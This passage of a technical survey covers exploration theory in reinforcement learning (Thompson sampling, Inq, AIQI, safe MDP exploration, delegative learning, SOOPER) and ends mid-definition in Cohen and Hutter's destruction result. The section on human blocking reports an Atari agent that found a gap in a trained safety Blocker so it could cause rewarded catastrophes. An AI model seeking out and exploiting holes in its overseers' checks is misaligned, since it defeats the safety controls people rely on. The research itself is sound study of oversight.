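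A Thompson sampler recovers in the example where the Bayes-optimal agent failed. In that example, action 0 always gave a reward of 1/2, while action 1 began to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step or never did. After trying action 1 without success at step 100, the Bayes-optimal agent never tried it again. Suppose the reward begins at step 500 and the sampler has not tried action 1 since step 100. At step 500, its chance of drawing an environment in which action 1 already gives the reward is about 0.8 per cent. The chance rises towards 1 in 103, so the sampler needs fewer than 130 draws on average to try the action again. When it does, it gets a reward of 1, which rules out the environment in which action 1 never gives the reward, and it takes action 1 from then on.

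In the general case, an agent can draw a wrong environment that predicts too much or too little reward. If it predicts too much, the agent discovers the error by following the policy that looks best in that environment. If it predicts too little, following its policy may not reveal the error, but the agent also keeps drawing better candidates, including the true environment, whose weight never falls to zero. The rewards it then gets are evidence against the pessimistic candidate.

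Chance makes this argument hard to turn into a proof, since a bad run of rewards may be mere bad luck. Leike and colleagues instead used the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate for its own behaviour. This behaviour includes, with a probability that does not vanish, the optimal policy of every candidate $\nu$ that keeps a substantial weight. Eventually, then, $\nu$ and the true environment $\mu$ nearly agree on what both of their optimal policies would achieve:

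$$V^{*}_{\mu} = V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\mu}}_{\nu} \le V^{*}_{\nu} = V^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu} \approx V^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\mu}$$

So the optimal policy for the sampled environment is also close to optimal in the true one. The argument works for any discount function.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal because the agent commits to each environment it samples. Leike and colleagues describe a case in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts a two-step detour that may lead to a large reward. After one step of the detour, an agent that knew there was nothing at the end would turn back, but the Thompson sampler continues. If there is nothing at the end and $\gamma = 0.9$, turning back has a value of 0.45 and continuing has a value of at most 0.405. This shortfall of at least 0.045 recurs infinitely often.

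Thompson sampling tests only policies that might be optimal, whereas BayesExp also explores regions it knows to be poor. Thompson sampling therefore wastes less effort, but it can still explore too much. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ stays with the 0.99 lever and forgoes about 10 units of reward. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers on average and forgoes about 500 units. Thompson sampling can also explore too little. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues cite bandits in which the quickest way to learn is to take an action already known to be inferior, which Thompson sampling hardly ever does.

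### Convergence in mean and weak optimality

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling converges in mean: $\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] \to 0$, where $\delta_t$ is again the shortfall from the agent's present position. Since the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability that it exceeds any fixed positive amount at step $t$ going to zero. Aslanides and colleagues, however, later listed Thompson sampling as weakly optimal. They define weak optimality as convergence "in mean" but give the formula for the average over time. The 2019 paper that introduced Inq and the 2020 paper that proved the destruction result also call Thompson sampling weakly optimal.

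Neither property implies the other. The policy that pulls a bandit's worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal but does not converge in mean. An agent can also converge in mean without being weakly optimal. One such agent divides time into blocks, with block $k$ running from step $2^k$ to just before step $2^{k+1}$, and independently for each block spends the whole of it on the worse lever with probability $1/k$. Its expected shortfall goes to zero. But the probabilities $1/k$ have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad blocks, and each one makes up about half of all the steps so far when it ends. In the bandit with odds of 2/3 and 1/3, the average shortfall returns to about 1/6 or more each time.

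Convergence in mean implies something close to weak optimality. If the expected shortfall goes to zero, its average over time does too, and so does the probability that the average shortfall exceeds any fixed positive level. Weak optimality also requires that, with probability 1, the average eventually stays below any such level. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling achieves this, and in 2017 they still claimed only convergence in mean. Thompson sampling may therefore be weakly asymptotically optimal, but the theorem that the later papers cite for this does not prove it.

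Leike and colleagues showed that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, measured from the start, in a recoverable environment if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than time. The theorem requires recoverability so that an agent that does well from its current position also does well compared with the best policy from the beginning. Neither this theorem nor the convergence theorem gives a rate.

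The discounting determines which environments the regret result covers. With weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon grows roughly as the square root of time, and many familiar environments are recoverable, including every finite MDP in which all states can be reached from one another. Geometric discounting also meets the theorem's conditions on the weights, but many of these MDPs are not recoverable under it.

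### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Like BayesExp, Inq seeks information, but it doesn't commit to a burst of exploration. It explores through "expeditions", which are $m$-step plans that maximize expected information gain and specify a response to each possible observation.

At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, both those that would begin now and those that would have begun $k$ steps ago, with $k$ less than $m$. It takes the next action of each with probability

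$$q_{m,k}(h_{<t}) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m}(h_{<t-k})\right\}$$

Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m}(h_{<t-k})$ is the expected information gain of the best $m$-step expedition from the point where it began, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. The total probability of exploring is the sum of these terms:

$$q(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k < \min(m,t)} q_{m,k}(h_{<t})$$

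Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues later used the same formula to decide when an agent should hand control to a mentor.

The first term in the minimum caps the total probability of exploring at 1. Expeditions of one step can take up at most half of the agent's choices, those of two steps a sixth, and those of three steps a twelfth. The second term makes exploration fade as the agent runs out of things to learn. Inq completes an expedition only if it chooses it at every step, which has a probability of at most 1/144 for two steps and 1/46,656 for three. This is very inefficient, but it allows strong optimality. Because Inq decides afresh at each step whether to explore, its value is never far below that of its Bayes-optimal policy when the probability of exploring is low.

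The proof that exploration fades relies on a prior with finite entropy. AIXI's prior, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy, so Inq's prior makes complex environments slightly less likely, with weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Suppose that the best $m$-step expedition has an expected information gain of $V$. Inq follows it to the end with a probability of at least $q_{m,0}^m$, so it expects to gain at least $q_{m,0}^m V$, which is no less than $q_{m,0}^{m+1}/\eta$. Added up over a lifetime, these gains cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. Allowing for the $m$ different ways of dividing time into blocks of $m$ steps, and for the difference between the agent's beliefs and the true environment, this gives

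$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t} q_{m,0}(h_{<t})^{m+1}\right] \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

The right-hand side is finite, so with probability 1 the exploration probability for each length $m$ goes to zero. The total exploration probability also goes to zero, because the caps keep the probability of long expeditions very small.

This bound is very loose. With 1,024 equally likely candidates and $\eta = 1$, it allows an expected 710,000 steps at which Inq has at least a 0.1 probability of beginning a one-step expedition. For three-step expeditions and a probability of at least 0.01, it allows about 2 trillion. Inq may well explore this often for far fewer steps, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for any particular lifetime.

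It remains to show that the values converge. Once the probability of exploring is close to zero, every $m$-step plan must have a low expected information gain, since otherwise the formula would make Inq explore more. The information gain of a plan is a weighted average, over all candidates, of how much each candidate's predictions differ from those of the agent's mixture $\xi$. For the true environment this gives

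$$\mathrm{KL}_m(\mu \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \frac{V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m}(h_{<t})}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})}$$

for every $m$-step plan. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so the right-hand side goes to zero. The agent therefore learns what any plan of that length would bring. If its horizon is bounded, some fixed $m$ covers almost all the reward it cares about, and the Bayes-optimal action becomes nearly optimal in reality. Inq takes that action almost all the time, so its shortfall converges to zero with probability 1, which is strong asymptotic optimality.

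The paper assumes a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting, and suggests that probably no agent can be strongly optimal without one. With a growing horizon, the agent might come to care about more distant rewards faster than it can learn about them. Strong optimality implies convergence in mean, so the regret theorem also applies to Inq, but only in the narrower set of environments that are recoverable under a bounded horizon. No computer can run Inq with all computable environments as candidates, but a computer can run it with a finite list of candidates.

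Experiments compared such a version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in John Aslanides's software package AIXIjs (*AIXIjs*, 2017). The agents moved around square grids of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells, seeing only which neighbouring cells were walls. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Results were averaged over 50 runs, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 1$, a planning horizon of six steps and 600 simulated futures for each planning calculation. All three agents did about equally well on the small grid. On the large one, Inq matched BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling.

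The paper attributes the difference to draws in which the dispenser was more than six steps away. A Thompson sampler that couldn't plan that far acted at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to visit new cells. This reflects a limit of the approximation more than of Thompson sampling itself, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ the next six steps carry only 6 per cent of the total weight. The experiment shows that Inq's exploration is usable in a simple setting, but the grids had no rare events or traps, so it doesn't test the feature that sets Inq's theorem apart.

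### AIQI, a model-free agent

All these agents maintain beliefs about environments and use them to plan. Most practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning that the agent learns directly which actions lead to high reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in general environments.

For each available action, AIQI estimates the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It makes these estimates by Bayesian updating over a list of possible predictors. Each prediction takes $H$ steps to check, so AIQI divides its time steps among $N$ separate predictors, with $N$ at least $H$, and each handles every $N$-th step. With probability $\tau$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest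 estimate.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can be made strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal for any $\varepsilon > 0$. This means that, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays below any given number larger than $\varepsilon$. The result assumes a "grain of truth", which requires each list of predictors to contain the correct one for AIQI's own behaviour, which itself depends on the list. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

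The exploration rate must satisfy $\tau \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent can explore on at most one step in 10,000, and it must keep doing so forever. The constant rate solves the problem of the rarely opening door because the door opens infinitely often and the agent has the same chance of exploring each time. Exploring forever also causes a permanent loss, so the theorem allows a shortfall of $\varepsilon$.

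AIQI therefore still tries every action, including any that are fatal. With two actions and the numbers above, it takes each with a probability of at least 1/20,000 at every step, and the proof depends on this minimum. The proof compares AIQI's policy with the best alternative using sequences of about 390 actions that AIQI would almost never take in full. The error bound grows by a factor of 20,000 with each action in the sequence, so the guarantee applies only once the prediction error is below roughly $10^{-1682}$.

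An agent still has to explore even if a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable. In the example where action 1 begins to yield reward at an unknown step, an agent that stops trying it will end up 1/2 short in some version of the environment. To guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon < 1/2$ in every version, the agent must therefore try action 1 infinitely often. Kim and Lee suggest replacing AIQI's random exploration with knowledge-seeking exploration, which would change how the agent chooses its experiments, though it would still have to keep making them.

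## Safe exploration and delegation in Markov decision processes, from 2012

From 2012 onwards, several researchers working with MDPs stopped requiring an agent to become optimal in every environment. They let the agent leave part of the environment unexplored so that they could limit its risk of falling into a trap. Every such method needs some knowledge of the dangers that the agent does not get from its own trials. This knowledge may come from prior beliefs, the similarity of neighbouring states, a person, or a policy already known to be safe.

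### Keeping a way back

A novice helicopter pilot hovers so low at first that switching off the engine still gives a safe landing. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this habit into a rule. Suppose the experimenter may recall the agent at any time, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The agent may follow an exploration policy $\pi$ only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would probably bring it home from wherever the recall finds it:

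$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,P_{\nu}(\text{the agent gets home} \mid \pi \text{ until the recall, then } \pi_r) \;\ge\; c$$

The sum runs over the MDPs that the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs, and the user chooses the safety level $c$. Among the policies that meet this level, the agent chooses the one it expects to yield the most reward and new information. The agent must know its home state and have beliefs about the transitions that let it judge whether a state is safe before going there.

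One of their examples is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. At one point, if the agent moved east, its return path would cross an unseen square. One of the five equally likely heights would block that path, so the chance of getting back is 0.8. An agent with a safety level of 1 does not move east, however much it could learn there, but an agent with a low enough safety level does.

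Some simpler versions of the rule fail. A list of forbidden states would not be enough, because risk accumulates with repeated visits. If each crossing of an icy ledge carries a 1 per cent risk of a fatal slip, a policy that crosses it twice is fairly safe, but one that crosses it 100 times has only a 37 per cent chance of survival. It would also not be enough for every candidate MDP to contain some way home, because the way back might be up in one candidate and left in another, and the agent would not know which to take. The formula therefore requires a single return policy for all candidates.

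Averaging the candidates into one MDP fails too. If a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, then in the averaged MDP it opens on half of all attempts. An agent that tries ten times is almost sure to get home in that MDP, but its real chance is one half.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy passes the test is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. They replaced the test with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The new test uses the averaged MDP but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of a transition. Any policy that passes it also passes the original test, though the agent may reject some safe policies. In the grid example, the stricter test gives a risk of 0.4 for moving east, instead of 0.2.

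They then simulated a rover on a map of 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. In 15,000 steps, an explorer without the safety rule, whose method relied on mistakes being recoverable, reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units of entropy before getting stuck in a crater. Rovers with the rule learned more, with reductions of 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. A rover that applied the test to the averaged MDP without the penalty did as badly as one with no safety rule.

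The guarantee limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk, because the algorithm replans after every step and treats the current position as the new home. At a level of 0.98, each plan may carry a 2 per cent risk of being unable to return. If every step carried the full 2 per cent, the chance of still being able to return would fall below one half after 35 steps. Most steps carry far less risk than that.

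The rule also bars any irreversible choice, good or bad. In Heaven or Hell, neither place has a way back, so no policy passes the test at a high safety level, even if the agent knows which action leads to Heaven. Requiring reversibility is a cautious substitute for judging value, and the agent gives up every reward it can reach only through an irreversible action.

### Enlarging a known safe set

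Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, studied an agent that knows its environment's deterministic transitions but not which states are safe. Each state has a hidden safety score, and the agent must avoid states that score below a threshold $h$. It can take noisy measurements of the score of its current state.

Such an agent needs a safe place to start and some reason to expect that nearby states resemble one another. The method assumes a starting set of safe states, all reachable from one another within the set, and a known constant $L$ that limits how fast the score can change with distance. It also assumes that the score is smooth enough to model as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. If the agent is confident that the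 score at state $s$ is at least $\ell(s)$, it can classify another state $s'$ as safe without going there whenever

$$\ell(s) - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; h,$$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states. Before entering $s'$, it also checks that it can reach the state from the safe set and get back through states it has already classified as safe. Among the safe states whose measurement might enlarge the set, it visits the one with the most uncertain score.

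For example, an agent might explore a corridor of cells one metre apart, with $h = 0$ and a score that changes by at most 1 per metre. The agent measures 2.5 in its own cell, with a margin of error of 0.2, so the true score is at least 2.3. The next two cells must be safe, since the score can drop by at most 2 over that distance. In the farther cell it measures 1.4, so the true score is at least 1.2 and one more cell must be safe. In that cell it measures 0.6. The true score may be as low as 0.4, so the agent cannot be sure that the next cell is safe, and it stops. The rest of the corridor may be safe, but the agent cannot establish this without taking a risk.

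Within this limit, the theorem guarantees, with a probability chosen in advance, that the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run and that, after a finite number of measurements, it has found every state that any algorithm could have classified as safe from the same start at the same accuracy. "Complete" exploration therefore covers only the region that the agent can reach safely, and the agent is not compared with one that knows what lies beyond that region.

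Turchetta and colleagues also tested the method on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. Their rover explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds of measurement. A version that checked slopes but not whether the rover could return soon got stuck in a state with no safe exit. Another version checked for a way back but relied on a flat map of the planet instead of checking slopes, and it drove over the edge of the crater. The experiment used narrower margins of error than the theorem requires and was designed to keep each step safe, not the run as a whole. Turchetta and colleagues explain that every step beyond the known region uses up part of the permitted probability of failure, so guaranteeing safety over a long run makes the agent very conservative.

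Smoothness limits the harm that one small experiment by this agent can do, just as recoverability does for an ordinary learner. Smoothness doesn't help when the danger comes without warning, as in Heaven or Hell.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A human supervisor can supply knowledge that is hard to write down as a score or a prior. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with deep reinforcement learning. A person watched an agent play an Atari game, which was slowed down to give the person time to intervene. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

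Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the experimenters chose events to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

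Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stopped getting examples of what happened there, and its probability of going back drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

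An early Blocker for Road Runner failed in a more worrying way, because an agent that gains from a catastrophe will in effect search for the Blocker's mistakes. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, which is worth more points than a poor attempt at the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to catch it. The Blocker's training data contained few images like this, so it failed to intervene, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. Correcting labels in the training data for twenty minutes and then retraining cut the rate by a factor of 20.

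Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour. In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned some caution would attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. They put the cost for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, at a year or more. These figures belong to an era of very slow learners, but part of the problem doesn't depend on the algorithm. The rarer a danger is, the longer a supervisor has to watch to provide examples of it.

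### Delegative reinforcement learning

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, a person doesn't have to watch the agent all the time. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor, who chooses the action. The agent sees the advisor's action and its result. Kosoy argues that people already know how to avoid traps in any task they can do, but that this knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to formalize. Delegation lets the agent learn it from the advisor's behaviour.

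The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ candidates. Each one combines an MDP with a policy $\upsilon_k$ for the advisor, so it specifies both how the world works and how the advisor would act in such a world. All candidates share the same finite sets of states and actions and the same known rewards, and the list must include the truth. In each candidate, the advisor has to satisfy two conditions in every state:

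- It never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run, as the discount factor approaches 1. This excludes every action that leads into a trap.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$.

Kosoy calls such an advisor $\varepsilon$-sane. The standard is low in most respects. In a bandit, where no action is fatal, an advisor who picks levers at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would stay safe but do no better than chance. The agent therefore has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe and find out for itself which of them are good.

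To do this, it uses a form of Thompson sampling, with a new draw at the start of each interval of $m$ steps. Before taking an action $a$ in state $s$, it checks whether

$$\upsilon_k(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{for every candidate } k \text{ that it has not discarded.}$$

If the condition holds, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, at least one remaining candidate implies that the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and discards any candidate whose weight falls below a threshold $\lambda$. If it discards the candidate it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check and delegates when no action does.

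The check works because the true candidate is normally still on the list, so an action that passes is one the real advisor sometimes takes in this state, and the real advisor never enters a trap. The agent doesn't have to know why an action is safe or what would happen if it were not.

Kosoy's pair of mirror-image environments illustrates the rule. In each, one of the actions $a$ and $b$ gives a reward of 1 and the other is fatal. Suppose the agent draws the candidate in which $b$ is fatal and wants to take $a$. Under the other candidate, the advisor would never take $a$, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the other candidate, and the agent takes $a$ from then on. It avoids the trap with a single delegation and loses no reward.

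The agent learns more slowly from a less helpful advisor. Suppose there is also an action $c$ that gives reward 1/2 and changes nothing, and the advisor takes $c$ nine times out of ten and the best action otherwise. The agent learns nothing from seeing $c$, because the advisor takes it equally often under both candidates. The agent therefore has to delegate ten times on average to learn which of $a$ and $b$ is safe.

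The regret bound uses the strict measure, which compares the agent with the optimal policy from the same starting state. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that, for a suitable choice of $m$ and $\lambda$ and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, it is less than

$$C\left(N^{6}\,\ln N\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + A\right)(\kappa + 1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

in every environment on the list. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ measures how many units of reward a non-fatal mistake can cost. As the agent becomes more patient and $\gamma$ approaches 1, its regret goes to zero. Except with a small probability that also goes to zero, the number of delegations is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Multiplying the horizon by 10,000 therefore cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and requires about ten times as many delegations, which take up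 a much smaller share of the agent's time.

To prove this, Kosoy first bounds the average regret over the candidates by a constant times a sum of four losses:

$$\lambda N \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{m} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\lambda}} \;+\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,m\ln N}{\lambda^{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\right)$$

The term $\lambda N$ accounts for the risk that the agent discards the true candidate, after which its safety check may fail. If the agent never discarded candidates, one with a weight of one in a billion could force it to delegate, so it has to accept some of this risk.

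The term $\kappa/m$ accounts for the lasting effects of intervals spent on the wrong policy. Since the agent avoids traps, each such interval leaves it at most about $\kappa$ units worse off afterwards. About $1/((1-\gamma)m)$ intervals carry significant weight under discounting, which gives a total of $\kappa/m$ after scaling by $1-\gamma$.

The other two terms follow from a limit on how much information the agent can gain, as for BayesExp and Inq. Here the limit is $\ln N$ nats. If the candidate the agent follows brings less reward than the true one would, the candidates disagree about the rewards to expect, so the agent learns from the rewards it receives. This gives the square-root term. The agent also learns when it delegates because an action fails the check. In that case, under one candidate with a weight of at least $\lambda$, the advisor takes this action with probability above $\varepsilon$,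 and under another the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore brings an expected information gain of order $\lambda\varepsilon$ or more, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\lambda\varepsilon)$. The last term accounts for the reward lost in the intervals that delegations interrupt.

Setting $\lambda$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $m$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ makes all four terms shrink at the same rate, which is where the power of one quarter comes from.

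The bound is loose. With ten candidates, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the factor in front of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is about 86, even if $C$ is only 1. The bound is therefore below 1, the maximum possible regret, only for horizons of more than 55 million steps. The algorithm also needs the discount factor as an input. The more important result is that an advisor with quite modest abilities makes sublinear regret possible in environments with traps. Plaut and colleagues later extended guarantees of this kind to infinite state spaces, and other researchers have given mentors a similar role in environments that are not MDPs.

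Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, let the learner request a different kind of help, a rollout, which is a record of the transitions that occur when something else carries out a policy the learner specifies. In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps and needs only about $\log T$ transitions from rollouts. For a horizon of $T$ steps, Kosoy's bounds correspond to a total loss of order $T^{3/4}$ and about $T^{1/4}$ delegations. The comparison is rough because Maillard and colleagues use their own notion of "active" regret and a different class of environments.

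The two kinds of help also require different things from the helper. Whoever provides a rollout doesn't need any skill, because the learner chooses the policy. That policy may be fatal, so the rollout has to happen where a fatal outcome does no harm, such as in an accurate simulator. Kosoy's setting is meant for surgery, rescue work or an expensive spacecraft, where no simulation captures everything that matters. The advisor there has to act safely in the real environment.

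### Blocking and demonstrating

The supervisor in Saunders and colleagues' work protects the agent from traps by blocking dangerous actions, and so has to recognize them when the agent proposes them. Kosoy's advisor also protects the agent, but by demonstrating safe actions, which doesn't require recognizing the dangerous ones.

Suppose a traveller crosses unfamiliar country with a local guide who always takes the ridge, as everyone in the village does, and has no idea that the marsh below is deep enough to drown in. The guide would not object if the traveller proposed crossing the marsh, but a traveller who follows Kosoy's rule will notice that the guide never goes that way. The traveller will stay out of the marsh as long as there is one remaining candidate hypothesis in which it is fatal and guides avoid it. Habit, training and imitation can keep people away from dangers they could not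 describe, and only a demonstration passes on this kind of knowledge.

Saunders and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their experiments by using only what they call locally avoidable catastrophes, which a change of course can still prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the supervisor could see the paddle approaching the forbidden zone and move it away. Losing a point often can't be prevented this way, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To block that mistake, the supervisor would have to understand the game well enough to foresee the consequences of a move that looks harmless. Avoiding a trap in a complicated environment may well require the same foresight.

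One advantage of blocking is that the supervisor doesn't need to be good at the task. An agent under Saunders and colleagues' scheme can discover a strategy no person would have thought of, as long as the supervisor sees nothing wrong with it. Kosoy's agent takes an action only if the advisor might have taken it in the same state. If the marsh is shallow and crossing it saves a day's walk, but the guide never enters it, the agent may never learn about the shortcut. Kosoy's theorem excludes this problem by assuming that, in every state, the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action. That is a strong assumption when people hope the agent will outperform its teachers.

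The agent's own behaviour can make both arrangements less reliable. It may propose actions unlike any the blocker has judged before, as happened in Road Runner, or delegate in situations the advisor would never have got into. A careful driver's safe habits at moderate speeds may be useless to someone who takes the wheel in the middle of a skid. Kosoy's conditions therefore have to hold in every state, including those the advisor would normally avoid.

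### Starting from a safe policy

A program can also act as the advisor. Engineers often have a controller that is safe but performs poorly, developed in a simulator or from recorded data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that falls back on such a controller while it learns a better one. SOOPER handles continuous states and actions, such as the position and steering of a car.

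SOOPER treats safety as a budget. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted cost of an episode must not exceed a limit $d$. Before taking an action $a_t$, the agent adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate $Q_c$ of what it will cost to take this action and then hand control to the safe policy. It goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d.$$

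Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. If the discounted estimate for the rest of the episode is 5, the total is 9 and the agent can take its action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over. The agent raises the estimate wherever its model of the environment is uncertain, so the safe policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar regions than in familiar ones.

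The agent looks for better behaviour mainly by running simulations in its model. Each simulation ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over, and the agent is then credited with a low estimate of the reward the safe policy would collect. This encourages the agent to find behaviour that does better without using up the budget. A bonus for visiting uncertain regions leads it to collect data that make its estimates less pessimistic, which gradually enlarges the set of policies it can use.

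This agent can take actions that its fallback policy never demonstrates, because it judges new actions with a model instead of waiting to see the advisor take them. But it needs stronger assumptions about the environment. The dynamics, rewards and costs must change smoothly, at rates known in advance, and random disturbances must follow a normal distribution. The agent's uncertainty estimates must contain the true dynamics, and the fallback policy must stay within the budget in every environment the agent initially considers plausible.

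Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode, with a probability set in advance. Its total regret over $N$ episodes, compared with the best policy that respects the budget, is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that the agent could learn about the dynamics from roughly that much data. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$, as it does when the dynamics are smooth enough. Several earlier methods guaranteed only that the final policy would be good and allowed poor performance until then.

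Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using a fallback policy from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five, and did at least as well as any competing method that also stayed within it. It also stayed within the budget when the fallback policy came from two million recorded transitions, and in a task where the agent saw only camera-like images. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a fallback policy from a simple physics simulator. In five runs, the car was collecting about twice as much reward as the fallback policy by the end of training, and it did not exceed its budget during training.

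This is much better evidence of practical use than a rover on a simulated map, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover the implementation, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. Nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the estimated range.

The safety guarantee also concerns expected cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, then, ignoring discounting, the agent may collide in one episode out of ten. This is a sensible standard for scraped tyres, but if a collision destroys the car, the agent would lose the car after ten episodes on average. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states and learning from a single run without resets to future work. SOOPER's regret bound depends on starting each episode from a fresh state, which an agent in a real trap cannot do.

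## The 2020 proof that asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated

The safe explorers developed for MDPs leave part of the environment untried, but an agent like Inq, which is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, cannot. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that such an agent must keep trying everything it can. In an environment that stays dangerous and never becomes perfect, this eventually destroys the agent or leaves it unable to reach the danger. The 2021 journal version, written with Elliot Catt, adds experiments and has the words "or Incapacitated" in its title.

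### Lasting opportunities

The theorem concerns what an agent could bring about, so it requires a definition of a lasting opportunity. Suppose an agent works in a building where one room has a console with a red button. Holding the button down for three steps in a row has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, and the agent doesn't know this.

A context is a set of finite histories. It occurs at step $t$ if the history so far belongs to the set, so a context can describe any situation, such as "the agent is at the console" or "the last reward was 0". A context is decidable if a program can always determine from the history whether the agent is in it.

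An event is a set of infinite histories, and it happens if the agent's complete history belongs to the set. For example, "the agent never presses the button" is an event. No finite history can confirm it, so some events don't correspond to any context.

An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there are

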